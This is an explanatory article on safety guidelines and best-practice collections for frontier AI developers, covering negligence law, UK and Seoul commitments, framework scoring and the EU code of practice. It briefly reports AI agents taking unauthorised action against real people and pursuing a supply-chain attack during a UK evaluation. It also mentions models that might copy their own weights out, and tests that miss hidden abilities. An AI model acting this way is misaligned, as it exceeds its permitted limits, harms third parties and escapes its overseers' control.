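# Published safety guidelines and best-practice collections for AI developers

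## Why developers ask what counts as enough, and what guidance can answer

Safety guidelines for AI developers describe how companies that build AI models can meet a safety duty or keep a safety pledge, but they are not themselves law. Governments, standards bodies, companies and independent groups publish them. A best-practice collection, or repository, is a public, updated set of example practices, tools or company documents that other developers can copy. Most of this material concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines that group differently.

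The guidelines exist because legislators and courts word safety duties loosely. A developer typically owes "reasonable care", or has promised "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" measures, and none of these terms specifies how much is required. Before a release, though, developers mostly have to decide how much to do, including how many weeks to test, how many outside testers to use, how many staff to assign to watch for misuse afterwards, and whether to protect the model's weights (the files that hold the trained model) against ordinary criminals or against a foreign intelligence service. Developers can always do more in each area, but doing so adds expense and delay.

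In the United States the duty comes mainly from negligence, the part of tort law that makes people pay for injuries they carelessly cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that tort law will largely govern frontier AI development until governments regulate it in advance. Courts have begun to hear the first large batch of suits, including several over suicides that the plaintiffs blame on chatbots.

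*Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a 2024 essay by another law professor, Bryan Choi, discusses what a court would look for. A jury ordinarily decides, after the injury, what a reasonably prudent AI developer would have done. That level of precaution is the standard of care, and a developer who falls below it is at fault. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, but the law does not expect a reasonable developer to have adopted cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to take up. Much of what a safety team argues about lies between those two points. There is no single official benchmark, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, expects courts to piece the standard together from various sources.

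Engineers have long tried to define "reasonable" software development, but Choi finds sharply divided camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because few companies build commercial models and they use similar methods. Even so, he leans towards using the test for doctors and lawyers, who are at fault only when they depart from an established practice of their profession, which can be the practice of a minority school. That would give developers a more predictable answer, but it would also let a handful of competitors determine how careful they have to be through their own conduct.

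### Doing what everyone else does

The best-known American ruling on that difficulty is *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Judge Learned Hand (1932) had to decide whether the tugs' owner was at fault for sending them out without working radio receivers.

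Working radios would have made the difference. The morning weather bulletin forecast increasing winds, and the evening one forecast "fresh to strong" winds. One northbound master, who knew the substance of the morning report and saw the barometer falling, took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater that afternoon, and three other tows followed. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* passed the breakwater around midnight and kept going. They had private radio sets on board, partly as toys, but the sets did not work, and the owner neither supplied nor checked them.

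Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radio, so the owner had done no worse than most of the trade. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Teachers still assign the passage, as Whitney does in *Case brief* for an economics course.

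Hand decided the case on a narrow ground. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom. In that situation, he thought it enough that an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that some owners had seen the need for one. Lawyers tend to cite the case for the broader proposition that universal practice is no defence, but the narrower reasoning may turn out to be more important for AI, where developers' practices differ a good deal.

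Safety frameworks are the closest thing frontier developers have to a written custom. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it finds, judges and reduces severe risks from its models. A typical framework lists the harms that worry the company, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each harm, it sets the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, describes the tests for that level, and lists the protections the company will have in place before it releases such a model. It usually also says who decides. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. A developer can learn a lot about current custom from its rivals' frameworks, but after *The T. J. Hooper* it cannot count on matching the average being enough. If even one rival has described a cheap safeguard that works, a plaintiff can argue that the developer should have used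 it, just as the tugs in that case should have carried radios.

### Rules and standards

Legislators could remove the doubt by deciding in advance what counts as enough. Legal scholars use "rule" for a command whose content is set before anyone acts ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour") and "standard" for one whose content a judge or jury decides afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Standards in this sense are different from technical standards, the numbered documents that engineers write, which are discussed later.

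The law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two largely as a question of who has to work out the right conduct, and when. A rule takes more work to write, because the authority has to find the answer before anything has happened. A standard takes less, but everyone subject to it has to guess what it requires, usually with a lawyer's help, and a court has to work out the answer again after the event. Rules are therefore more efficient where the same situation comes up often, and standards where situations are rare or varied. Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. He treated the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be as simple as a single speed limit or run to many pages of exceptions.

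Suppose it takes $5 million of research to find out how much testing for biological-weapons risk is worth its cost. An agency that writes a rule spends that money once, whereas under a standard each of ten developers has to spend it or, more likely, spends less and guesses. This favours a rule. But if models change enough in a year to make the answer wrong, the agency has to spend the $5 million every year, and in between developers follow a rule they know is out of date. Developers also know things about their own models and costs that no agency knows, and a standard lets them act on that knowledge.

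Guidance is an attempt to get some of the benefits of both open-ended duties and detailed rules. The duty stays in the statute or case law, and the detail goes into a document that is easier to revise.

### Too much care, or too little

A vague legal standard raises a company's legal fees, and it can also lead the company to take too much care or too little, even if the company is indifferent to risk and looks only at expected cost. The usual reference for this second effect is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). The mathematics is in their working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

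A developer might choose among three levels of care before a release. With no care, there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, so the expected harm is $100 million. Spending $30 million on care lowers the expected harm to $40 million, and spending $60 million lowers it to $25 million. If a court finds the developer careless, the developer pays for the whole harm. The last three columns show the developer's expected cost, including care and damages, under a clear law that requires the middle level and under two kinds of legal uncertainty.

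| Level of care | Cost of care ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Total for society ($m) | Bill, clear law ($m) | Bill, liability chances 100%, 90%, 0% ($m) | Bill, liability chances 40%, 35%, 30% ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Middle | 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 66 | 44 |
| High | 60 | 25 | 85 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |

The middle level of care is best for society, and under a clear law the developer chooses it. Now suppose juries are so demanding that a developer at the middle level still loses nine cases in ten, while one at the high level never loses. Moving from middle to high costs another 30 and prevents only 15 of harm, but it cuts the developer's expected damages from 36 to zero. The developer therefore chooses the high level, because its total cost is 60 instead of 66, and society is worse off by 15.

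In the last column, the developer will probably escape liability whatever it does. Moving from no care to the middle level would cost 30 and reduce harm to the public by 60. But it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only 26, from 40 to 14, so the developer takes no care.

Calfee and Craswell put this in general form. Let *x* measure how lax the company is, *L(x)* the expected harm, and *F(x)* the chance that a court holds the company liable. At the level *x*\* that is best for society, the company's gain from being slightly laxer is

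[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*)

The part before the minus sign is the added harm that the company will probably not have to pay for, which pulls it towards taking less care. The part after the minus sign pulls it towards taking more, because being slightly more careful lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all. If the expression is positive, the company takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much. This can happen even when courts are unbiased. Calfee and Craswell give a case in which the courts' errors fall evenly on both sides of the best level of care and excessive care is still quite likely.

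These results depend heavily on how courts count damages. In the table, a careless developer pays even for harm that proper care would not have prevented. If courts charged only for the extra harm, a developer at the middle level facing the demanding juries would pay the difference of 15 nine times in ten, for a bill of 43.5, and would no longer have a reason to go to 60. Calfee and Craswell prove that when courts count damages this way, uncertainty can lead only to too little care. They add that common-law courts sometimes charge the full amount when carelessness only raises the probability of an accident. Carelessness would affect most severe AI risks in this way.

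So few cases have been decided that it is hard to say which column is closer to the position of AI developers, but the last column looks more likely for the worst harms. A plaintiff has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and Choi expects developers to argue that further safety measures would not have prevented it. That argument lowers the chance of liability at every level of care.

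Calfee and Craswell's remedies were to adjust the damages or to move the official standard up or down, and both require knowing how uncertain the standard is. Guidance addresses the uncertainty directly. The later article *Probabilistic Compliance* concludes that lower uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions and also leaves them better off. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why big companies lobby for clear rules, even less favourable ones. A company that already does what suits it best gains very little by adjusting its care to new uncertainty, while the added risk of a regulator's disapproval hurts it directly. So developers who ask what counts as enough are not necessarily seeking a lower standard.

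A more drastic approach removes the question altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that makes a frontier developer pay for catastrophic harm it causes, however careful it was, on the ground that these companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. In the table, such a developer would face the same totals as society (100, 70 and 85) and would choose the middle level without a jury having to define it.

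That works only if the company can pay. Suppose it is worth $4 billion and the accident would cost $10 billion. Its expected damages at the three levels of care shrink to 40, 16 and 10. Under the model bill's rule, its total costs become 40, 46 and 70, so it takes no care. Under a clear negligence standard, it would still choose the middle level, which would cost it 30, compared with 40 for taking no care, because the middle level frees it from liability. So even people who distrust the developers have some reason to want the standard of care spelled out.

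### What clear guidance contains

The sentence "Developers should carry out appropriate red-teaming before release" doesn't change the chances in the table. (Red-teaming means having people deliberately try to make a model do harm.) It is so vague that any developer can believe it has complied, and any plaintiff can still dispute that. The table below rewrites the sentence so that a developer could act on it. All of the figures are invented.

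| What the guidance has to settle | The sentence rewritten |
| --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Any company that offers the public a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. |
| The action required | Before release, testers try to get the model, with its safeguards on, to help make a dangerous pathogen. |
| The level that suffices | Ten testers from outside the company, three of them trained in microbiology, spend 400 hours in all. In the last 100 hours nobody gets a complete answer to any of 50 set questions. |
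| The evidence to keep | Prompts, answers, testers' qualifications and the name of whoever approved the release, for five years. |
| Worked examples | Pass: testers break the safeguards in hour 60, the company repairs them, and the other 340 hours produce no complete answer. Fail: the company's own engineers do all the testing. Fail: the company tests one version and releases a later one. |
| Permitted alternatives | An automated attack tool may replace half the hours if it found at least as many weaknesses as people did in a side-by-side trial. |
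| The legal effect | Following this paragraph is evidence of reasonable care against biological misuse. It has no bearing on cyberattacks. |
| The date for revision | The paragraph lapses after 18 months unless the publisher renews it. |

The level that suffices is the hardest of these to write. Whoever sets it at 400 hours has to justify that number over 200 or 4,000, and Choi notes that early AI standards leave the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment because experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. The worked examples can partly make up for this, since people may agree that a practice is inadequate even when they disagree about what is enough. Few people could say in the abstract how independent a tester has to be, but the case of the engineers testing their own model is easy to judge, and it rules out a good deal. Choi similarly suggests that AI needs lists of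 worst practices like those that already exist in cybersecurity.

Developers have most reason to dislike the row on evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of tort suits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which outsiders depend on them to do. A company that looks hard for dangers also creates records that a future plaintiff could use against it. If guidance requires those records and offers nothing in return, a cautious legal department may well advise against following it. A developer's interest in guidance therefore depends heavily on what it gains by following it.

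### What following it earns

Plain advice is among the least binding kinds of guidance. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells employers that its guidance is not compulsory, but that those who follow it "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law" (HSE, 2024). That assurance carries some weight because HSE also inspects workplaces, although "normally" means it is not a guarantee. Advice can also affect employers who never agreed to it. The law firm Howes Percival reports that British inspectors taking enforcement action often refer to trade associations' guidance, even when the employer is not a member.

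Guidance has a clearer role in American negligence law, where a jury can weigh it as evidence of care. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance carries less weight, giving a developer what Choi calls "persuasive evidence, though not automatic proof" of reasonable care. This is because, under *The T. J. Hooper*, a whole industry's practice may be too lax. If legislators or an agency turn the guidance into binding law, violating it can by itself establish that the conduct was unreasonable.

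A stronger device is to reverse the burden of proof, as Britain has done for workplace safety since the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. HSE can approve a code of practice, whether its own or someone else's, but it must first consult the government departments and other bodies concerned and obtain a minister's consent. It then issues a notice stating when the approval takes effect and which legal provisions the code covers. HSE can revise an Approved Code of Practice or withdraw its approval after the same consultation and consent.

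Ignoring an approved code is not an offence, but it can shift the burden of proof to the company, though only in criminal proceedings. For example, a code might call for a fixed guard on a cutting machine, while a factory relies instead on a light beam that stops the blade. If prosecutors prove that the guard was missing, the court treats the breach as proved on that point unless the factory satisfies it that the light beam met the legal requirement. HSE also assures employers that those who follow a code are doing enough on the matters it covers, this time without the qualifier "normally". The arrangement is attractive for a technology that changes quickly because a company may use a better method if it can show that the method works.

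Under European product law, anyone who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI does not carry that presumption.

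The strongest legal effect guidance can have is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from some or all liability if it followed named guidance. Some US states already reward companies for following a named framework. In the worked example, a complete safe harbour at the middle level would remove both kinds of blur. The developer's expected cost at that level would fall to 30, less than the 60 it would otherwise spend to satisfy demanding juries or the 40 it would otherwise risk by doing nothing. Weaker legal effects can also be enough. If following guidance only cut the chance of liability at the middle level from 90% to 70%, the expected cost would be 58 and the developer would stop overspending.

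The same arithmetic applies when guidance sets the required level of care too low. If a safe harbour covers a developer that takes no care, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to take any. The public then bears the whole expected harm of 100, which is worse for society than the 85 it would have had from a developer worried about juries.

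## Government advice without legal force: the UK list of processes and the Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before it opened an international AI Safety Summit. The document has no legal force and lists nine areas that a frontier developer's safety policy might cover. The government had asked the leading AI companies to publish their policies in time for the summit, and it wanted readers to have something to compare them with.

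Six of the nine processes came from promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023: testing models, sharing information about them, securing their weights, taking reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders, labelling AI-generated material, and researching risks. The government added two more, monitoring for misuse and checking training data for harmful material. It put one further process, "responsible capability scaling", at the top of the list, and this later became the safety framework.

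### How responsible capability scaling works

The idea is for a company to decide in advance how much risk is too much and what it will do when a model reaches that level. For example, a developer worried about cyberattacks assesses the risk before training a model, partly by testing earlier models. It then writes down a threshold, for instance that it will not release a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It defines the threshold by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed it. It also sets a lower threshold, so that it has safeguards in place before the model reaches the higher one.

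For each threshold, the developer commits to specific safeguards and reassesses the remaining risk once they are in place. It tells the government when a model reaches a threshold and again before release. If the safeguards are not ready, it pauses training or restricts access to the model, having warned customers that this could happen. It releases the model in small, reversible steps before large ones, because a model cannot be recalled once its weights are public. The board may approve the policy, named people are responsible for key decisions, and outsiders check that the company follows the policy.

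The UK list is fairly complete on what to do but much weaker on how much to do. The government advised developers to give outside evaluators "sufficient time", and more of it for riskier or more complex models, but that could mean four days or four weeks. For judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it offered the example of risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That phrase is familiar from British safety law, and it leaves developers with the same open-ended standard they hoped the list would explain.

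The thresholds have a similar problem. The government wanted observers to agree on whether a model had crossed one, but it admitted that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of observations to catch every risk, so it suggested that developers also weigh expert forecasts and odd results from exploratory work. That seems sensible, but observers tend to disagree about that kind of evidence.

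### Who chose the practices, and what they count for

The government gave only a general account of how it chose the practices. It said it gathered them "after extensive research" and worked with companies, research institutes, academics and civil society groups. Frontier developers were already using some of them, while academics or civil society groups were still considering others. A practice could therefore count as "emerging" if a credible group was using or proposing it, even if it had no record of preventing harm. The government warned that some practices might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable".

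The UK government called the list "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It did not recommend any particular combination of items, and it told readers to take their own legal advice before adopting any of them. It thought companies themselves were best placed to judge what applied to them. A frontier developer that adopted all nine processes did not get even the qualified assurance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives to employers who follow its guidance. A claimant's lawyer could still cite the list as evidence of which precautions people knew about in 2023, but the developer's lawyer would cite the disclaimers in response.

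### The promises made at Seoul

Seven months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to the first process on the UK list by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

Under the commitments, each company had to explain in its framework how it assesses risks over a model's whole life, including before training and before release. It also had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below them, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one anyway. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all, a much firmer position than the 2023 advice to prepare for a pause.

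The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting the commitments, to report publicly on their progress (except for sensitive commercial information and details that would themselves create risk), and to explain what part outsiders played. They kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, but promised to disclose and explain any changes. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments contained no penalty for breaking them.

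The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, tried to help companies write their frameworks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper by its researchers, appeared in March 2025, after the deadline had passed and most of the frameworks were already public. It summarised current thinking among companies, governments and academics on how to write a framework, covering risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. As in 2023, "emerging" described what people in the field were doing or recommending.

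### Who published

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR, an evaluation organisation that keeps a count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic published first, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published theirs before the Seoul summit. Magic, a coding start-up, and the Korean company Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA came next, most of them close to the Paris deadline. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

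Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung Electronics, were in neither group. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments.

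Three of the companies published their frameworks before the pledge existed, so those frameworks cannot be credited to it. The pledge seems to have had more influence on the other nine, since seven of them published under deadline pressure, though some might have written a framework anyway. It had the least effect on several developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so they cannot be recalled if a danger is discovered later.

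### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a document fulfilled part of the Seoul commitments. To assess how much the twelve documents committed their owners to, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each one against 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They came from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

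One criterion, for example, is that the company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each area. It could state this as a number of deaths for biological weapons and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or it could describe a scenario. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and 75%, 90% or 100% for fuller treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, one for governance and the other for everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

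The marks were low. Anthropic came top with 34% and OpenAI followed with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Best single company | Best score on every criterion combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
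| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best framework on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 80%. Each would average 40%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 80%. Stelling and colleagues did this calculation over all 65 criteria and got 54%, three times the median. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks up any generous marking, but the gap is still large.

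The gap is also legally relevant under *The T. J. Hooper*, since a plaintiff can use the scores to see which rival has promised what on each criterion. A rival's promise would not settle a case, because it doesn't show that a precaution works or is cheap. But it does make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have been expected to think of the precaution.

Companies scored lowest on analysing risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The government's 2023 advice had asked for thresholds that several observers could apply and get the same answer, but many of the companies' thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors' models. If all of them do that, each can relax its standards because the others have.

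Almost no framework had a process for discovering kinds of danger the company had not already thought of, and no company scored above 10% on this measure. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Governance was also weak, even though developers could have copied the risk officers and internal auditors that other industries have long had. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

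Stelling and colleagues also found that revisions to some frameworks made commitments vaguer or softer without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised at Seoul to explain their changes. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. The month before, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

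### How much weight the scores bear

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious and includes many things that were not part of the Seoul commitments, so an 18% score does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Stelling and colleagues thought low marks might be natural in such a young field. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came third. The researchers disclosed this, but it is still a reason to treat G42's rank with some caution.

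A company's rank depends on what evidence the scorer counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI counted only what was in each company's framework, whereas AI Lab Watch also counted other evidence, such as safety research. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's uses wording that leaves more to the company's discretion.

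The biggest limitation is that the scores are based on documents rather than conduct. A company that ignores its thorough policy would outscore one with careful engineers and a two-page policy. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also show only whether a company has promised a process, not whether the process is any good. For example, a threshold can be clear but too high to catch a dangerous model.

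The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, likewise treats the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain, because there is little evidence on how they work in practice. Such evidence is hard to gather, since measuring a framework's effect would require knowing what a company does internally and what it would have done without the framework. The severe accidents that frameworks are meant to prevent may also be too rare to count. Stelling and colleagues concluded that, for now, the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

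### Guidance for the people who test models

Governments have meanwhile begun to write more detailed advice on a much narrower subject, how to test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In 2025, the AI Security Institute and other members held workshops in San Diego, where researchers and companies looked for points of agreement on testing. The AI Security Institute reported from a meeting in Seoul that the network completed its first guidance document in July 2026 (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

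NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's model. It covers tests that a computer runs and marks, often using one AI model to grade another's answers. The network advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start, and to check that the chosen test measures it. It also advises them to avoid tests on which all the best models already score about the same, to watch for models that have seen the questions in training, and to compare a sample of the computer's marks with human judgments.

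Testers should also try hard to get the model's best performance, or they may report that it lacks an ability it has. This matters for the thresholds in safety frameworks. If a company promises extra safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability, a poorly run test that misses this ability can let the company release the model without those safeguards.

Much of this is specific enough to follow, though "sufficient time" is not. The guidance is specific partly because the network limited what it covers. It leaves out deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs nearly all of these. The NAAIMES document refers readers elsewhere for some of them, and the network plans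 to give particular attention to agents next. Following the guidance gives an evaluator no legal protection, though agreement among ten governments' institutes may give its methods some weight with customers and regulators.

### The UK institute's return to best practice

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute again addressed developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which warned that progress in AI had overtaken several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The government had noted in 2023 that a risky system could cause harm when used inside the company, but most effort since then had gone into testing before release.

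The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a recent incident in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations. The institute published an incident report, changed the security of its testing, and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on).

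The October statement sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, and its plan to develop them with companies and other governments. These practices and controls could later contribute to formal technical standards. The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The official position on legal force had hardly changed in the three years since the first British list.

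### Members of Parliament ask for powers

The day after the institute published its statement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on whether this was good enough. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, followed by the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

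The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on 18 November. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. Eight of the ten gaps the MPs identified closely match practices the government suggested to developers in 2023.

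| What the government suggested in 2023 | What the committee found lacking in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Let outside experts test models before release | Legal powers to get access to models |
| Let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy | Independent verification of safety claims |
| Put security in place before even internal use, where the risk calls for it | Sufficient controls on internal use, training and containment |
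| Tell the authorities what risk remains before release | Evidence of safety before release |
| Report incidents and near misses to the authorities | Mandatory incident reporting |
| Prepare to pause if safeguards are not ready | Powers to restrict or halt deployment |
| Consider the risks before making a model open-source | Sufficient safeguards for irreversible release |

The other two gaps concern liability and the protection of whistleblowers. The overlap suggests that the two sides mostly agree on what a careful developer does but disagree about whether anyone should be able to require it. The committee's proposed remedies include targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

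Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar view in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused". It also found that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, though those businesses are often less able to find the risks.

### The case for staying voluntary

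The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies have handed over their models. Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reports the institute's director as saying that developers submit models for testing before release, though no law requires it, because they want to know about dangers in their own software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. A company that volunteers a model may also be more helpful than one legally ordered to hand it over, although nobody seems to have measured this.

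The pace of change is another argument against legislation. The director did not expect mature standards while developers were preparing for far more disruptive technology. The institute's October statement tends to support this argument. If Parliament had written the practices of 2023 into a statute, some of them would now be out of date. The argument is strong against detailed rules but much weaker against a legal right to test models, because such a right need not specify the tests and so can't become outdated in the same way.

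Britain also has limited power over AI developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. If Britain demanded too much, a company could keep a model out of the country, and the institute might then see less than it does now. But relying on goodwill has not worked with every company either, since some frameworks are missing.

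In the American debate, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require companies to collaborate with government and others. In Britain, that collaboration is in doubt. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise think highly of the institute, warn that its early access to models has come under threat and that it cannot compel a company to share one. Companies' goodwill is also least dependable when a test result might delay a valuable release, which is when the institute's access is most useful.

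On balance, the MPs seem right about access and incident reporting, where the law would only require companies to do what the more cooperative ones already do. The case for writing detailed safeguards into statute is weaker. The government has not taken a position on either. In a letter to the committee in September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

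As a middle course, Parliament could follow Britain's approach to workplace safety by imposing a briefly worded duty to prevent harm and leaving the detailed practices to an approved code. Someone would then have to decide how much testing is enough, which the government left to the companies in 2023.

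## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a briefly worded duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 56 leaves the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

A developer must evaluate its model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Systemic risk means large-scale harm specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes from Article 51. The Act does not specify how much evaluation or security is enough, so developers have much the same problem as under American negligence law, except that they answer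 to a regulator instead of a jury.

The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, organised the drafting of the code, but independent experts wrote it. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes two tiers. The baseline covers transparency and copyright for every developer of general-purpose models, and the second tier adds safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk.

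### The ten commitments

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments. The right-hand column gives one of the more definite requirements under each.

| Commitment | What the developer promises | A definite requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Framework | To write, follow and update a safety framework | Reassess it at least every 12 months |
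| 2. Identification | To find each model's systemic risks | Always include four named risks |
| 3. Analysis | To test the model and estimate the harm | Have outsiders test it too, with two exceptions |
| 4. Acceptance | To decide whether the risks are acceptable | Proceed only if they are |
| 5. Safety | To build in protections | Make them "sufficiently robust" against attack |
| 6. Security | To protect the model from theft | Defend at least against insiders and well-funded criminals |
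| 7. Model report | To explain all this to the AI Office | Report by the day of release |
| 8. Responsibility | To assign responsibility, staff and money | Cover oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
| 9. Incidents | To track and report serious incidents | Report within two to 15 days |
| 10. Records | To document the work and, where necessary, publish summaries | Keep technical documentation for ten years |

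The code's security commitment requires a developer to protect its model weights against, at minimum, an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The group is assumed to have good hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The developer must also guard against insiders, and the code counts AI models as possible insiders because a model might copy its own weights to outside systems. Protection against foreign intelligence services is required only if the developer expects an attack from them.

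A model needs none of this protection if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. It may become more important over time, because each better open-weight release frees more models from the security commitment.

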